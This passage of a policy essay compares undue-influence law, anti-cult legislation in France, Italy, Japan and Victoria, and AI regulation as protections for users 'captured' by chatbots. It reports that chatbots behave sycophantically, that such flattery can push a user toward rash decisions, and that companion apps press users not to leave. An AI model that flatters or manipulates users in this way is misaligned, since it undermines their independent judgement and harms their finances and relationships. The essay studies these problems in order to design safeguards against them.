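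Under the doctrine of undue influence, an English court can set aside a gift or contract obtained through improper pressure. A claimant can prove the pressure directly or rely on a presumption. To raise the presumption, she has to show that she placed trust and confidence in the other party and that the transaction calls for an explanation, as a gift of her savings would but a birthday present would not. The other party then has to show that she acted freely. In some relationships, such as doctor and patient or religious adviser and follower, courts assume that one party had influence over the other, so the claimant only has to show that the transaction calls for an explanation.

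The usual way to rebut the presumption is to show that she had independent advice. In *Royal Bank of Scotland v Etridge (No 2)* (2001), the House of Lords set out what this advice should involve. It decided eight cases together, mostly about wives who had offered the family home as security for their husbands' business debts. The bank should ask for confirmation that a solicitor has advised the wife, and send the solicitor the financial details. The solicitor should meet her without her husband, explain in plain language that she could lose her home, tell her she has a choice, and ask whether she wants to go ahead.

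Advice of this kind does not always show that a person acted freely. Lord Nicholls, who gave the leading judgment, noted that a person can understand a transaction fully and still be acting under someone's influence, so courts weigh the advice with the rest of the evidence. A person captured by an AI adviser could likewise understand every risk explained at such a meeting and still sign.

The *Etridge* procedure is still a good model for an outside contact. The woman's sister could ask for the actual figures, meet her with the chatbot closed, and tell her plainly what she could lose. The doctrine would probably help her less. A court can cancel a transfer, but it can't give back six months or a job, and the company behind the chatbot usually receives only a subscription fee from the user. In *Etridge*, the wives could challenge the banks because the banks had reason to suspect the husbands'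 influence. A bank that lends money for a bicycle business will seldom know that the plan came from a chatbot.

Under rules in force since 2018, American stockbrokers have to make reasonable efforts to get the name of a trusted contact for each individual customer's account. The customer can decline to name one. The contact cannot trade or withdraw money, but the broker may call them about suspected financial exploitation. A related rule lets the broker put a temporary hold on payments from an older customer's account while it investigates. Japan's donation law protects access to advice by forbidding fundraisers to use threats to stop a person from consulting someone else before donating.

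OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was exploring a way for adults to name a trusted emergency contact in ChatGPT. Such a contact could help someone who writes about suicide, but an alert designed for emergencies would probably never go out for someone who is calmly planning to quit their job.

### Delay before a large step

Under the Catholic Church's 1983 code of law, anyone who wants to join a religious order for life must spend at least a year as a novice and then at least three years under temporary vows before taking permanent ones. The wait gives them time to discover that the life doesn't suit them. But they spend most of it in the community they may join, so they get little information from outside that community.

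Since October 2024, British payment firms have been able to delay a payment for up to 72 extra hours to investigate it if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer. This power would not cover the woman with the bicycle plan, because nobody is defrauding her. She would need her bank to agree to a hold, and the bank has no duty to offer one.

AI products can now take some of these steps for their users. OpenAI designed its ChatGPT agent, introduced in July 2025, to ask for permission before consequential actions such as purchases. This prevents accidents, but a captured user will give permission at once. A setting chosen in advance could protect the user better, for example by making the agent wait 30 days before sending a resignation letter.

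### Making psychological pressure a crime

French legislators considered creating an offence of "mental manipulation" before they passed a law on abusive groups in 2001. The Conseil d'Etat (2023), the government's legal adviser, recounts in *Avis sur un projet de loi* that they could not define the offence without restricting personal freedom too much. They instead punished people who abused the weakness of someone already in a state of subjection.

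The law of 10 May 2024, which the Journal officiel (2024) published as *Loi no 2024-420 du 10 mai 2024*, removes the need to prove abuse. A prosecutor now has to show three things:

1. The accused used serious or repeated pressure, or techniques likely to impair the victim's judgement.
2. This put or kept the victim in a state of psychological or physical subjection.
3. The subjection seriously damaged the victim's health or led to an act or omission that seriously harmed them.

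The maximum penalty is three years in prison and a fine of €375,000. It rises to five years and €750,000 if the offender leads a group devoted to such subjection or acts online or by digital means, and to seven years and €1 million if two aggravating circumstances apply.

Supporters in the Assemblée nationale argued that the new offence closed a legal gap and would help victims get compensation. But according to the Sénat's *Renforcer la lutte contre les dérives sectaires* (2024), the Senate's law committee thought the offence duplicated existing ones and could confuse the law on domestic violence. The committee wanted the government to apply the laws it already had, and criticised it for neglecting prevention, training and money for the courts.

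The Conseil d'Etat objected to the very broad scope of the first draft. The government then limited the offence to direct pressure on an identified person, so that a general speech on social media would not count, and the Conseil accepted this version as precise enough. But the word "direct" does not appear in the article as enacted, so it is less clear that this limit still applies.

The heavier penalty for digital means might apply to someone who used a chatbot to dominate a victim. It seems less likely to apply to a chatbot's ordinary sycophancy, because French criminal law generally requires intent for offences this serious. Prosecutors would need to find a person or company that meant to place the user in a state of subjection.

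Vague wording can make such a law unconstitutional, as happened in Italy. The penal code there once punished *plagio*, which meant bringing a person under one's power so as to reduce them to total subjection. The Constitutional Court struck the offence down in 1981 because nobody could say precisely what conduct it covered or how to prove that someone was in total subjection.

### The Victorian proposal and its critics

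The Parliament of Victoria committee made 39 recommendations, including that the state's Law Reform Commission review ways to criminalise group-based coercion. The Commission would report by July 2028, and the government would introduce legislation by February 2029. The committee wants the review to consider an offence based on a pattern of conduct. The threshold would be high, requiring control pervasive enough to suppress a person's capacity to live, think or act independently of the group. Consent would not be a defence if it resulted from the coercion.

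Doherty (2026), a critic of the inquiry, argues in *Anti-Cultism Down Under. 1. The Victorian Inquiry Report Release Debacle* that "group-based coercion" is a new name for brainwashing. He points out that most witnesses at the hearings were aggrieved former members or other critics of these groups. The Daily Declaration, a religious news site, quotes a related objection that a law treating high commitment, donations and lifestyle changes as signs of a cult would include many ordinary churches. The Australian Christian Lobby told The Daily Aus that existing criminal law is enough (*Victorian inquiry report leaks details of cult survivors*).

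The committee anticipated part of this criticism. It advised against defining "cult" in law, asked for a test of behaviour rather than belief, and warned that a badly designed offence could criminalise voluntary participation. A high threshold would protect most churches, but a court would then have to decide whether a member's capacity to think independently had been suppressed. That is close to the question in *Fishman* on which there was no scientific agreement.

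Japan's donation law largely avoids this problem by listing specific acts. Fundraisers may not refuse to leave someone's home, exploit a donor's romantic feelings, or frighten a donor with claims of spiritual insight into coming misfortunes. They also may not ask anyone to borrow money or sell their home to donate. A court can establish most of these facts without assessing anyone's will. However, the right to cancel a donation generally depends on the donor having felt distressed or confused. Lawyers for former Unification Church members objected that devoted believers give gladly. A captured user who pays for a flattering chatbot would have the same difficulty showing distress or confusion.

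Criminal law also condemns harm only after the damage is done, as a witness speaking for survivors noted at a hearing in December 2025 (Parliament of Victoria, 2025). Only one of that group's 16 recommendations was about criminalisation.

The committee tabled its report on 29 July 2026, and the Victorian government has six months to respond, according to Parliament of Victoria's *Inquiry into the recruitment methods and impacts of cults* (2026). The inquiry's page showed no response as of 30 November. The committee ceased to exist on 3 November, when Parliament expired and all committees ended, according to Parliament of Victoria's *Get involved*.

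The election on 28 November also changed the government. McIvor (2026), a survivor advocate, notes in *What Happens to the Cult Inquiry Now?* that three committee members now sit on the government side. But McIvor expects religious-freedom arguments inside the governing party and fears that ministers will quietly set the proposals aside. McIvor adds that Victoria's coercive control offence, passed in 2026, covers only intimate partners.

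### Rules against manipulation by AI

Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort behavior. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The Act also bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation.

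The ban may apply even if a company did not intend the harm, because the Act covers systems that have the effect of distorting behavior as well as those designed to do so. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 recognise that a system can pick up manipulative techniques in training, including from human feedback, which comes close to describing sycophancy. But each part of the test would be hard to prove in the case of the woman with the bicycle plan. She might have resigned anyway, the chatbot may have said nothing false, and an ordinary business failure might not count as significant harm.

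| Rule | Status | Main duties beyond saying that the chatbot is AI | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, ban on manipulation | Applies since February 2025 | Keep prohibited systems off the market and out of use | Fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| New York's AI companion law | In force since November 2025 | Detect signs of suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services | Attorney general, up to $15,000 a day |
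| California's companion chatbot law | In force since January 2026 | Publish a suicide-prevention protocol; limit sexual content for minors | Injured users can sue |
| China's rules on human-like AI | Draft published in December 2025 | Remind users to pause after two hours; allow easy exit; bring in a human in a crisis | Regulators |

The Chinese draft is the closest of the four to a rule against capture. It would forbid companies to design a service with the goal of replacing users' social contact, controlling their psychology or making them dependent. It would also ban using emotional traps to lead people into unreasonable decisions. The final rules may differ. A regulator might have trouble proving a design goal, since a company can build a very absorbing chatbot while aiming only to make it helpful. A state that decides which influence is unreasonable could also suppress unwelcome opinions,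 as critics fear with laws on religious groups.

An early version of California's bill would have required companies to take steps against unpredictable rewards that encourage people to keep using a chatbot, but legislators removed this requirement before the bill passed. The final law mainly addresses suicide and the protection of minors, so it does little for an adult who is gradually losing touch with other sources of advice.

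### Help with leaving

People who leave a high-demand group may need somewhere to sleep that night. The Parliament of Victoria committee found that some have no savings, rental history or identity documents, so they struggle to qualify for ordinary housing assistance. It recommended that any service a person approaches connect them to the right help, and that the state review its housing rules and consider funding former members who support each other. Volunteers currently provide that support without dedicated public money.

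Groups can also use a commitment to block a person's later claims against them. In 2015, an 86-year-old Japanese woman who had given the Unification Church more than 100 million yen signed a notarised promise never to ask for it back, a hard commitment that protected only the church. Within about a year, doctors diagnosed her with dementia. Japan's Supreme Court ruled the promise invalid in July 2024, citing her situation and how one-sided the promise was.

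Japan's donation law also gives people time to recover before they have to act. Someone who donated because of frightening spiritual claims can cancel the donation within three years of becoming free of that influence, but no later than ten years after making it. Miss Allcard, who sued six years after leaving the sisterhood, would probably have been too late under this rule as well.

A user can leave a chatbot in a moment, but the companion apps that Julian De Freitas and colleagues studied often pressed people to stay. The Chinese draft would require emotional companion services to stop promptly when a user asks to leave. European data protection law gives people the right to obtain a copy of their personal data and, with exceptions, to have it erased. A user who wants to leave should save a copy before deleting anything, because the transcripts may be the best evidence of how the chatbot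 changed her mind.

### What users can set in advance

OpenAI added break reminders to ChatGPT in August 2025. During long sessions, users see a message suggesting a break, but they can choose to keep chatting. The next month, the company introduced parental controls, which let a parent turn off memory and set hours when a teenager cannot use ChatGPT. A teenager can disconnect their account from the parent's, but the parent receives a notice.

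In November 2025, the companion service Character.AI ended open-ended chat for users under 18, after a short transition during which it limited them to two hours a day.

| Control | Can an adult user set it in advance? | Who can switch it off? |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT break reminder | No, the company decides when it appears | The user can dismiss it |
| ChatGPT quiet hours | No, designed for parents of teenagers | The parent, or the teenager by disconnecting, which alerts the parent |
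| Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors | No, the company imposes it by age | The company |
| Message limits on subscriptions | No, the company sets them | The user can often pay for more |
| Memory turned off, or a temporary chat | Yes | The user, at any time |
| Export or deletion of conversations | The user can plan a date but has to do it | The user can simply not do it |
| Phone time limit with a passcode | Yes | Whoever knows the passcode |

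The notice to parents is the idea in this table that would be most useful to adults. If a woman could ask the company to tell her sister whenever she turned off a limit, she could still turn it off, but not secretly. Until companies offer this, a phone's own time limit is a reasonable substitute if her sister chooses the passcode. The limit would need to cover the chatbot's website as well as its app, and she could still use another device.

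ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Gemini all offer chats that do not draw on previous conversations. On the first of each month, a user could ask the chatbot about her plan in such a chat, without saying that the plan is hers. This keeps months of accumulated praise out of the chatbot's input, but it does not remove the tendency to agree that comes from training.

None of these companies has published a trial showing that its reminders or limits keep people's judgement independent. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that an update had reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65% to 80% in conversations about mental health, but this measures the model's responses rather than their effects on users.

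Companies also have a financial reason to prefer mild safeguards. If one reminder reduces late-night use by 2% and another reduces it by 20%, the stronger one may protect more people, but the company may also lose more subscribers. The incentive depends partly on how the company earns money. Heavy users on a flat subscription cost more to serve, so the company may not mind if they talk less, as long as they renew. A company that sells advertising loses income when conversations end early.

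A company's safeguards can still be useful despite this conflict, since only the company can retrain its chatbot or see every conversation. But users have little way of checking a safeguard when the same company designs it, runs it and decides which results to publish.

### Outside inspection and its cost to privacy

France has a state body, Miviludes, that monitors abusive groups and receives reports from victims and their families. According to the Sénat, it handled 3,118 requests and reports in 2021, referring 20 to prosecutors and another 391 to other authorities, mostly regional health agencies. Its operating budget fell from about €120,000 in 2013 to €85,500 in 2019, so the low number of referrals may partly reflect a shortage of staff as well as a lack of evidence.

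State bodies that monitor others also need oversight. CAP LC (2026) reports that courts ruled against Miviludes several times in 2025, in disputes over what the group called abuses of power and refusals to release documents. CAP LC campaigns for freedom of conscience and has repeatedly sued Miviludes, so this is the winning side's account, but it shows that people can go to court to challenge a state body that monitors them.

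In Australia, some religious charities escape much of this scrutiny. *RSA welcomes recommendations from parliamentary inquiry into coercive control in cults* (Gladman, 2026) explains that "basic religious charities" are exempt from the governance standards and reporting rules that apply to other charities, and that the regulator cannot remove their leaders. The Victorian committee wants the state to press the federal government to abolish this category. Gladman represents a rationalist society that has campaigned for the same change. The reform would apply to all charities equally, so officials would not need to decide which religions are dangerous.

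In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm and how they make money from engagement. From July 2027, companies covered by California's chatbot law will have to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. Neither measure requires companies to publish how their chatbots affect users' contact with other people or willingness to change their minds.

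Outside inspection can expose the people it is meant to protect. The Daily Aus reported that when the Victorian committee released its report, it sent an email that revealed more than 300 email addresses, including those of survivors who had testified anonymously. A survivor advocate said she could not imagine a group's leader receiving that email without searching it for informants. A similar leak of chat transcripts would reveal far more about people than their email addresses.

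Deleting transcripts does not always remove this risk. In May 2025, a federal judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted, as possible evidence in a copyright case brought by the New York Times and others. OpenAI's duty to preserve new conversations ended that September.

Automatic alerts to a trusted contact would create another privacy problem, because most of them could be false. Suppose that 10,000 users have named a contact and that seven of them show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, which matches OpenAI's estimate of 0.07%. A detector that finds 90% of those seven and wrongly flags 1% of everybody else would send about six correct alerts and 100 false ones. Each false alert could embarrass a user and strain a friendship, and some users would stop confiding in anyone.

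A contact can often do the job without seeing every transcript. The company could tell the woman's sister that nightly use has doubled or that someone has removed a time limit, without revealing any of the conversations. The sister would already know if the monthly meeting had not happened. If she was worried, she could then ask to see the transcripts under the terms the sisters agreed at the start.
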